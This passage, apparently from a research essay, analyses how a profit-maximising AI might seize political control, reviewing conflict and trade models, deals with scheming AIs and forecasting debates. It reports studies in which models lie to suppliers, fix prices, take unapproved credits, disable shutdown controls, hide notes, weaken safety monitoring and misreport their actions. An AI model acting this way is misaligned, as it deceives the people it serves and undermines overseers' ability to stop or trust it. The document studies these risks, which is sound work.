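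Requiring certainty about the helper's loyalty seems too strict. In Gans's model the helper is certain to take everything, but a real AI would have to judge how likely that was, and the threshold rule applies to this choice too. If the factory AI can make 100 units without a helper, 10,000 with a loyal one and none with a disloyal one, it would maximise its expected output by switching the helper on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. An AI that valued units by their logarithm would want a chance of about 50 per cent. The risk Gans describes would therefore deter cautious AIs much more than reckless ones, which are more dangerous.

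The factory AI could also run more copies of itself, which might share its goal. It may not need a stronger AI to influence particular rules, since it can hire human lobbyists. The model is most informative about the later steps, where the AI would have to overpower people who resist.

### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a more pessimistic position. They consider AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying. By law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, so the AI has reason to resist. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

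| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Saklakov similarly finds that if an AI loses nothing by confronting people, they have reason to shut it down first, and no stable peace exists. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off.

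A treaty not to fight would not solve the problem either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as companies can. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading can continue until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking a peaceful opponent at the start. So if each side expects the other to trade, neither gains by fighting. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so peace isn't guaranteed.

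The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, which is too optimistic. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would value daily trades at about 11,500 and keep the peace, but it would value monthly trades at only about 380, however many it expected. The figures are only illustrative, but the example shows that trade has to be frequent or valuable, as well as long-lasting.

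The AI also has to expect trade to continue. If it would need people for only ten more years, it would compare an attack with the remaining trade, whose total value would shrink every year. Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful for a long time, even to AIs that were better at everything. Suppose the AI can spend an hour designing machines, which produces 1,000 paperclips, or maintaining its servers, which would take people 10 hours. It ends up with more paperclips by designing machines and hiring people for the maintenance, if those 10 hours of human work cost it less than 1,000 paperclips.

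This no longer holds if the AI is short of something that people need to stay alive, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI might remove the shortage, for example by developing fusion power. But an AI with an unbounded target would use the new energy too, and eventually run short of that or something else.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes conflict less likely among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups can hurt each other and will go on needing each other, so the results offer little guidance about an AI that expects humans to become unable to hurt it and expects to stop needing them.

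### When one side can win outright

War destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful division of them to fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent on average from war, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 per cent.

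The same arithmetic is less comforting when the sides are unequal. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent of all resources from war, and people could expect 4 per cent. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but people might have to accept as little as 4 per cent. If the AI could win with certainty and without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave them any share. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade gives no protection against an AI of unlimited power. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely strong before trade stopped protecting people, since people facing defeat could destroy the resources it wanted.

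An agreement also has to hold as the AI grows stronger relative to people. Suppose trade raises the factory AI's lawful output from 100 to 400 units, which raises its threshold for attempting a takeover from a 1 to a 4 per cent chance of success. If its earnings also raise that chance from 0.5 to 5 per cent, an AI that would have complied without trade now attacks. Salib and Goldstein would make the AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous. Fines could deter an AI that owns property, but somebody would have to notice the breach while people were still strong enough to act on it.

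One response is to make deals early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an AI that is secretly misaligned but never sees an opportunity good enough to risk getting caught. Its developers never learn of the misalignment, and a more capable successor later takes over. A deal in which the earlier AI revealed its aims in return for payment might have prevented the takeover.

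How much people would have to offer in such a deal depends on how the AI values large amounts of resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The paper proposes training AIs to value wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*), which can never exceed 1. Even if such an AI thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that people would pay, an offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day spread over time, would be enough.

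The AI accepts because it thinks payment slightly more likely than victory, and the size of the prize hardly matters to it. If it put its chance of victory at 99 per cent, it would accept only if it were even more confident of payment, so the proposal fails for an AI nearly certain to win. The paper recommends the proposal for earlier AIs, which could then help to make later ones safe.

Training may also fail to produce this attitude. Developers can test an AI's choices in gambles over thousands of dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to rule the world. Early experiments found that caution learned with small sums carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. An AI that valued every paperclip equally and understood what money could buy would have no reason to be cautious with money. To succeed, training would therefore have to change what the factory AI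 wants, so it could help developers avoid building the AI in the scenario but not bargain with it.

### If the AI also cares about law or people

A designer might try to give the factory AI scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. How strong they need to be depends on how much the AI stands to gain by seizing control. Suppose the AI values each unit equally, has an even chance of succeeding, and treats any attempt as equivalent to losing *K* units. In the original example, the attempt is worth 5,000 − *K* units and complying is worth 100, so the AI complies if *K* is above 4,900. If it were certain to succeed, *K* would have to be above 9,900.

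No fixed *K* is large enough to outweigh every possible gain. If control would yield a trillion units, a 50% chance of success outweighs any *K* below about 500 billion. Saklakov models an AI with good values as one for which confrontation has an extremely large cost, infinite in the limit. A finite cost, however large, is safe only if someone has correctly estimated the most the AI could gain.

Concern for each person has a similar problem. Suppose the AI could gain a million billion paperclips by taking political control from 8 billion people. It would hold back if it counted the loss to each person as worse than losing 125,000 clips. But the number of people stays roughly the same while the possible number of clips grows, especially if the AI could use material from space. If the gain were a thousand times larger, the AI would have to count each person's loss as worse than losing 125 million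 clips to hold back.

Even a very strong concern for people can't deter the AI from seizing control by itself, but a weak one can if the value of paperclips has a ceiling. If the highest possible value is 1 and lawful production already gives the AI 99.9 per cent of it, as in the earlier example of a billion clips, control can add no more than 0.001. Any concern for people that counts for more than 0.001 is then enough to deter the AI, even if it is certain to win.

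The other solution is a rule that no number of paperclips can outweigh, such as never taking part in a coup. The rule would have to apply to the AI's own actions. If the AI instead had to minimise the chance of a coup by anybody, it might seize power itself to stop others from doing so.

Concern for welfare carries the same danger. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and is very averse to catastrophe. Such an AI might refuse instructions that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to wipe out humanity to rule out something worse. The paper therefore advises developers to ensure that respect for rules, laws and human instructions limits any concern for welfare.

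Respect for the law has a different weakness, since many ways of gaining political influence are legal. An AI that would never bribe an official or hide a copy of itself could still buy competitors where the law allowed it, fund campaigns, hire former regulators and draft bills for legislators. It could also lobby to change laws that stood in its way. Refusing to break the law would rule out a coup, but might not prevent the AI from gaining decisive influence over a government.

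## What do present AI systems do when such steps are open to them?

Present AI systems sometimes lie, fix prices and break rules to reach a goal, though most follow the rules most of the time. Researchers have a lot of evidence about how these systems run businesses, some about how they respond to limits and shutdowns, and very little about politics. None of the studies described here shows an AI trying to influence public policy on its own initiative.

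Some experiments measure what a system can do when asked (ability), and others measure what it tends to do when it has a choice (propensity). The factory scenario requires an AI with both. A model that writes good lobbying letters on request may never write one unasked, and a model that readily fixes prices may reason too poorly to profit from it.

### Running a business

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and tries to make as much money as it can. Its score is its final bank balance. This is fairly close to an unbounded target, except that the target is in dollars instead of paperclips and the model plans at most a year ahead.

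Vending-Bench scores measure ability at steps 1 and 2 (improving the plant and acquiring more plants and inputs). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol at $14,428. Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,182.

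The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, came only 12th in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year. It recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper that describes it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. Its orders were also too small to get wholesale prices.

Real businesses have proved harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results from December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average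 loss, $89, but sold nothing. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the losses may be due more to the time limit than to the models' abilities.

### Lying and price-fixing

How the models earn their money is evidence of what they tend to do. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied a version of the simulation in which several models, usually four, run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. They analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent in 20 one-year runs. The models were instructed to run their businesses profitably, and were neither encouraged nor forbidden to deceive or collude.

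Li and colleagues classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for soft drinks and snacks and $3.00 for water.

The 12.6 per cent probably overstates how often the models meant to do wrong. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries. Li and colleagues could read a summary of the model's reasoning for 131 of these emails, and their main classifier found no confirmed intention to deceive in any. The models often made claims without checking them, even though they could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records. But the summaries are incomplete, and in 69 emails that looked innocent,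 the reasoning showed that the model knew it was misleading somebody.

Collusion made up about a fifth of the misaligned emails, or just under 3 per cent of all emails, and was more often deliberate. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which competing language models colluded and divided up a market without being told to.

Models were more likely to send a misaligned email if they had recently received one from the same competitor, or if their stock was low. Low stock raised the odds by 58 per cent, though the effect weakened when Li and colleagues used other companies' models to classify the emails. Falling revenue had no clear effect. Low stock directly limits what a business can sell, as the licence limited the factory AI, so the stock result is weak evidence that models behave worse under a binding constraint. More capable models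 were no more likely to send misaligned emails.

Andon Labs' reports on individual models show no steady trend over 2026. In May, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels but showed none of the deception or power-seeking of earlier Claude models (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. In other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It treated control over a competitor as a means to profit, though only at the scale of step 2.

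In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco and told each to earn more than the others. According to Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 still set a record, while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

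The three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, for example, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Some of this behaviour may come from the set-up. The web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes instructions saying that the less profitable competitors would be shut down. The models can also often tell that no real people are being harmed. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. A model that behaves badly in a simulation may behave better with real customers, but an owner would have to test that before relying on it.

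### Getting around limits and shutdowns

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most careful experiment on steps 2 and 3 (acquiring inputs and guarding against being stopped). It gives models seven ordinary office tasks at a computer terminal, designed to measure their propensity to take these steps without pushing them towards bad behaviour. Each task has an official route and a shortcut. The instructions never mention the shortcut, which the model finds in the files and tools.

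| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a token ledger through an audit | Reconcile the accounts | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service within its budget | Scale the services or ask for an extension | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Submit a computing job by a deadline | Use the assigned account or request a larger quota | Use a more privileged account |
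| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Pause if the maintenance blocks it | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save an AI training run from a cost-saving shutdown | Export a copy or ask for more time | Disable the shutdown controls |
| Finish an analysis before the computer's retirement | Submit it or ask for more time | Tamper with the shutdown to keep the computer |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the official handover queue | Hide notes for future sessions |

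The shortcuts for the audit, the budget and the computing job are small versions of step 2, because the model takes resources it has no right to use. Disabling a shutdown and hiding notes are closer to step 3, although the shutdown would stop a training run or a computer the model is using, and might not stop the model itself.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, which makes 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the files and services afterwards to see whether the model had taken the shortcut. It had done so in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent, including two that the researchers added by hand. The published differences between versions imply the following counts:

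| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with added existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

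Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the share of runs in which the models took a shortcut from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. This fits the licence example, where only a binding limit mattered. But even with the official route blocked, the models took no shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and mostly left the task unfinished.

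The two versions that allow the shortcut give the best evidence that models take it because it is useful. In those versions, models took the shortcut in 17 runs when it helped with the task and in only one when it did not. The instructions therefore allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases. Without those versions, the rate is 68 in 1,260, or 5.4 per cent, so the overall result hardly changes.

The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of runs on average, but few models or tasks were close to that figure. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 per cent, and two of those eight, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. The tasks about the budget, the rollout and the retiring computer produced 73 of the 86 cases.

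The models typically tried the official route before taking a shortcut. In one budget task, two models had done everything the rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other models review the records of all 86 cases. In 83 of them, the reviews confirmed that the model had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had also opened a document setting out the rules before it acted.

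Simple measures made the two Gemini models take the shortcut less often. When the researchers repeated the blocked version of the three worst tasks, these models took it in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a clearer statement of the rule, and an official way to report that the task was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved much more than Gemini 3 Flash. Such measures would not change the factory AI's behavior, because it values only output. Since they helped with the Gemini models, something besides the task evidently influences what those models do.

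Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. However, the tasks were short, with no lasting institutions to influence and no real consequences. Taking 500 credits to prevent a service from slowing down shows that a model will break a rule to finish a job, but not that it would seek more credits than the job needs. The tested models are also older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

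### Why the rates differ between tests

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built an earlier test, InstrumentalEval, to study whether reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The difference between its rates and the 5.1 per cent is not good evidence that models have become better or worse. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class InstrumentalEval as a less realistic test that mixes ability with propensity, whereas theirs measures propensity alone.

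The rate also depends on which situations the designers include. The same ten models would have scored 1.9 per cent if Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had run only the baseline version, and 17.6 per cent if they had run only the blocked version. A different score on InstrumentalEval could reflect a different mix of situations, with no difference in the models.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues decline to compare their rate even with that of the most similar study, a search for scheming in realistic settings by Hopman and colleagues (2026). Hopman and colleagues count the covert pursuit of goals that the task did not supply, while *Instrumental Choices* also counts open shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. The wording of instructions can also affect results. Some earlier experiments reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths problems, but a follow-up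 traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

### Incidents on real websites

AI companies have also seen agents get around restrictions outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

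These incidents are evidence of how the agents tend to behave, because nobody had told them to bypass restrictions. They make the results of *Instrumental Choices* harder to dismiss as products of an artificial test. The monitoring cases are the closest to step 3, since weaker monitoring makes an agent harder to stop. However, OpenAI thought these cases might be harmless over-persistence and had no satisfying explanation for them.

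These incidents are poor evidence of political aims. An agent that gets past a restriction on a government website is treating the site as an obstacle or a source of data, much as it would treat a shop's website. To show a political aim, an investigator would have to find an agent trying to change officials' decisions because the change would help with its goal. The false tip might have misdirected the police if they had believed it, but they treated it as spam, and it gave the model no power over them.

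The incidents do show that officials can be slow to learn of such actions. The Australian government heard about the June breach only in September. An AI that did have political aims might benefit from similar delays.

### Lobbyists, lawmakers and persuasion

Most of the evidence about step 4 (influencing particular rules) measures ability. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, told an OpenAI model to act as a lobbyist and judge, from summaries of bills in the US Congress, whether each bill was relevant to a particular company. The model was right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for always answering "no" and 52.2 per cent for the previous model.

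Nay also had the model write to the sponsors of relevant bills. Its first letter for a drug company failed because it supported a plan for the government to negotiate drug prices. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to hide that motive behind broader reasons. The next letter asked that negotiators take research and marketing costs into account. So the model could write a passable lobbying letter in 2023, but Nay supplied both the political aim and the concealment. Current models are far more capable, and the task doesn't look difficult for them.

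The simulation in *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was closer to the factory story because it gave a company a goal and had it face lawmakers. A language model played the company, which wanted to maximise its profit and capital, and others played its three workers. In one version, the simulated town began without laws, and an AI legislature added them in response to the workers' lawsuits. Whenever the legislature closed one loophole, the company looked for another way to cut wages or safety spending. Wang and colleagues don't report that the company tried to write the laws itself.

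In another version, the legal system was corrupt. Any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The company sued its workers about 4.3 times per run instead of 0.8, and made them work longer hours with less safety equipment. Wang and colleagues describe the company as influencing legislators and judges, but they built the bias into the simulation themselves. The experiment shows that a profit-seeking model will exploit a government that is already on its side, but not whether the model would try to win a government over.

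The July vending test contains a small example of a model appealing to an authority unprompted. When Opus matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Companies use regulators against competitors similarly. But Andon Labs had supplied the management's email address in case the models needed help, and Sol was asking for a penalty under the existing arrangements, not for a new rule. Management never intervened, so we can't tell from the test whether Sol would have sought more influence if the complaint had worked.

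Experiments on persuasion also measure ability, because researchers choose what the AI argues for. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Covert persuasion works much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single open conversation.

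For the factory AI, this would make an open campaign look more promising than a secret one, even though the AI needs to avoid attention. A 1-point shift could still decide a close vote if the AI could reach a whole electorate. But neither experiment tested whether changed opinions lead to changed laws, and company lobbying shows how uncertain that link is.

No comparable experiment exists for steps 5 and 6, where the AI would gain decisive influence over one government and then control all governments. A realistic test would need a government that the model believed to be real, and researchers would have to be sure the attempt could do no harm.

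### Asking a model what it would do

A much easier test is to ask a model what it would do. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a user told it to play "PaperclipGPT", whose only goal was to maximise paperclip production, and to describe its plans. The model first proposed making better use of the plant, then adding machines, entering new markets and making acquisitions. When the user said that all raw materials had run out, it suggested recycling, using new materials and lobbying governments for access to new sources. This sequence closely resembles steps 1, 2 and 4.

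But the user led GPT-4 to these proposals. GPT-4 kept adding warnings about human welfare, so the user asked it to predict what a version without those values would do. It listed propaganda, coercion of opposition leaders and infiltration of their organisations only after that, when the user asked about opponents. Its training data may also have included writing about paperclip maximisers, in which case it could have been continuing a story from that data. It had no factory, no money and nothing to gain from any of its proposals.

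Thorstad asked GPT-4o about giving people tumours to speed up cancer research, a scenario from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it refused. That refusal has the same weakness as evidence, although it points to the opposite conclusion. Thorstad also asked about collecting keys without opening any chests, and GPT-4o rejected that too, because the game awards points for opened chests. Both are well-known examples of what an AI should not do, so the model may have learned the approved answer along with the example. A language model sounds like a paperclip maximiser in one conversation and safe in the other, perhaps mainly because the questions were different.

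Models' accounts of their own past actions are also unreliable. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash took credits without permission and then described the transfer as approved by the finance department.

A model's stated principles can also fail to predict its behavior within a single task. In one of Andon Labs' simulations, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing, even in a simulation, as unethical and illegal. Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and passing it off as "market stabilization".

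## How should the probability of a long chain of steps be worked out?

To find the probability that every step in a chain happens, multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step, given that all the steps before it have happened. This is the chain rule of probability. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has already happened. For the factory AI, the factor for step 5 is the chance that it gains decisive influence over one government given that it has already bought up other plants, protected itself against being stopped and got particular rules changed, rather than the chance that an ordinary AI would gain such influence.

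Even when each step is likely, the whole chain can be unlikely:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

A single factor can also contain a chain of its own. To complete step 5, the AI has to seek influence over the government and then get it. If there is a 60 per cent chance it would try, and a 50 per cent chance it would succeed if it tried, the factor is 30 per cent. Someone who considered only whether the attempt would succeed would use 50 per cent, which is too high.

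### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would, by 2070, cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do.

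| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
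| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. For example, he gives premise 5 only 40 per cent because $1 trillion of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his estimate) is far short of humans losing all power, and people might well get the problem under control before it went that far.

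He warns that the numbers are unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Raising only premises 3 and 5, from 40 to 60 per cent each, gives about 12 per cent. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that premise 1 now looks much more likely than 65 per cent, but even setting it to 100 per cent raises the product only to about 8 per cent.

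None of these figures is an estimate for the factory scenario. Premise 5 is about the combined effect of all power-seeking AI systems, so it could be true even if no single system controlled a government.

### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think this way of calculating nearly always gives answers that are too low. Yudkowsky gave the alleged error its name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after looking at a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall.

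By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures gave him a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74 per cent. If he was equally likely to pass each of the two, his chance at each was about 86 per cent.

Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- **They don't condition properly.** In a world where Trump has won four stages, he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, and that should raise his chances at the fifth. People find it hard to change their minds far enough about a surprise they are only imagining.
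- **They avoid high numbers.** Most people feel overconfident saying 95 per cent, so they choose something nearer the middle. With enough stages, this makes anything look improbable, and a sceptic has a motive to add more stages.
- **They treat optional stages as required.** There may be several ways to reach the end, and some of them skip a stage on the list.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* puts the case against Silver more carefully. He might not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in August, since the nomination surprised many people. He more likely erred in the later stages, where he should have given higher odds to a candidate who had already passed the earlier ones. His sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, also turned out to be unnecessary because Trump had already won enough delegates.

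The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in March also knew how large Trump's lead was. And one forecast is weak evidence against a method.

Soares made the same charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the method more than the evidence.

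### What the critics have to show

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the probabilities can't be the mistake. A critic who thinks the answer is wrong has to identify a particular probability that should be different, or a way the event could happen that the list of steps leaves out.

Jeff Kaufman made roughly this reply in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called his work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that he could be frozen after death and later revived. He answered that every probability on his list was already conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he had not worried much that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also saw only one main route to success,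 so the list could not have left out much.

Kaufman admits that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of Kaufman's body staying safely frozen for many decades. The most likely explanation might then be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later steps more likely too.

Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will end up buying the product, and he says it does much better than guessing the total directly. Another reader, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament, reported that the best forecasters there used it all the time. But the method's success in business doesn't show that it works well for AI, because a business can count how many customers complete each step. A forecaster has to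 guess how likely an AI that changed a law is to go on to take over a government, since there are no cases to count.

Carlsmith knew about the alleged fallacy when he wrote his report, and repeated his calculation with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent, as before. This is a weak check, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent.

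Soares provides a better one, because he chose his numbers quickly and didn't adjust them. For the three-premise version he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. For the six-premise version he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. Adding steps lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by 8 percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference between 5 and 77 per cent.

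Comparing their three-premise versions shows where most of the difference comes from:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070. | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones, once in use, disempower humanity. | 20% | 95% |

The last row alone makes Soares's total almost five times as high as Carlsmith's. It reflects a disagreement about how AI would fail. Carlsmith thinks people might see serious but limited failures first and respond to them. Soares thinks an AI able to do $1 trillion of damage could probably kill everyone, so there would be few such warnings, and that people would waste them anyway.

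Carlsmith found some of this persuasive and wrote that he was thinking of revising premise 5 to allow for a closer link between very damaging failures and complete disempowerment. The charge of bad conditioning was more useful than just naming a fallacy because it pointed to a specific correction.

Carlsmith also argued that some claims are true only if many things happen. His example is a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Refusing to break that prediction into parts would make it look more likely than it is. So the number of steps should depend on what the claim requires. Soares agrees that claims differ in this way, but thinks Carlsmith is wrong to count AI disaster among those that require many things to happen.

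### When one fact affects every step

Bad conditioning does the most harm when one unknown fact affects all the steps. Suppose nobody knows how strong the factory AI will be compared with its opponents. There is a 30 per cent chance that it will far outclass them, in which case it has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of six steps. Otherwise, it has a 50 per cent chance of passing each step.

The average chance of passing a step is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50, or 63.5 per cent. Multiplying 63.5 per cent by itself six times gives 6.6 per cent. But the right answer comes from working out the two cases separately:

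- A strong AI passes all six steps with a probability of 0.95⁶, or 73.5 per cent. Multiplied by 0.3, this is 22.1 per cent.
- An ordinary AI passes them all with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. Multiplied by 0.7, this is 1.1 per cent.

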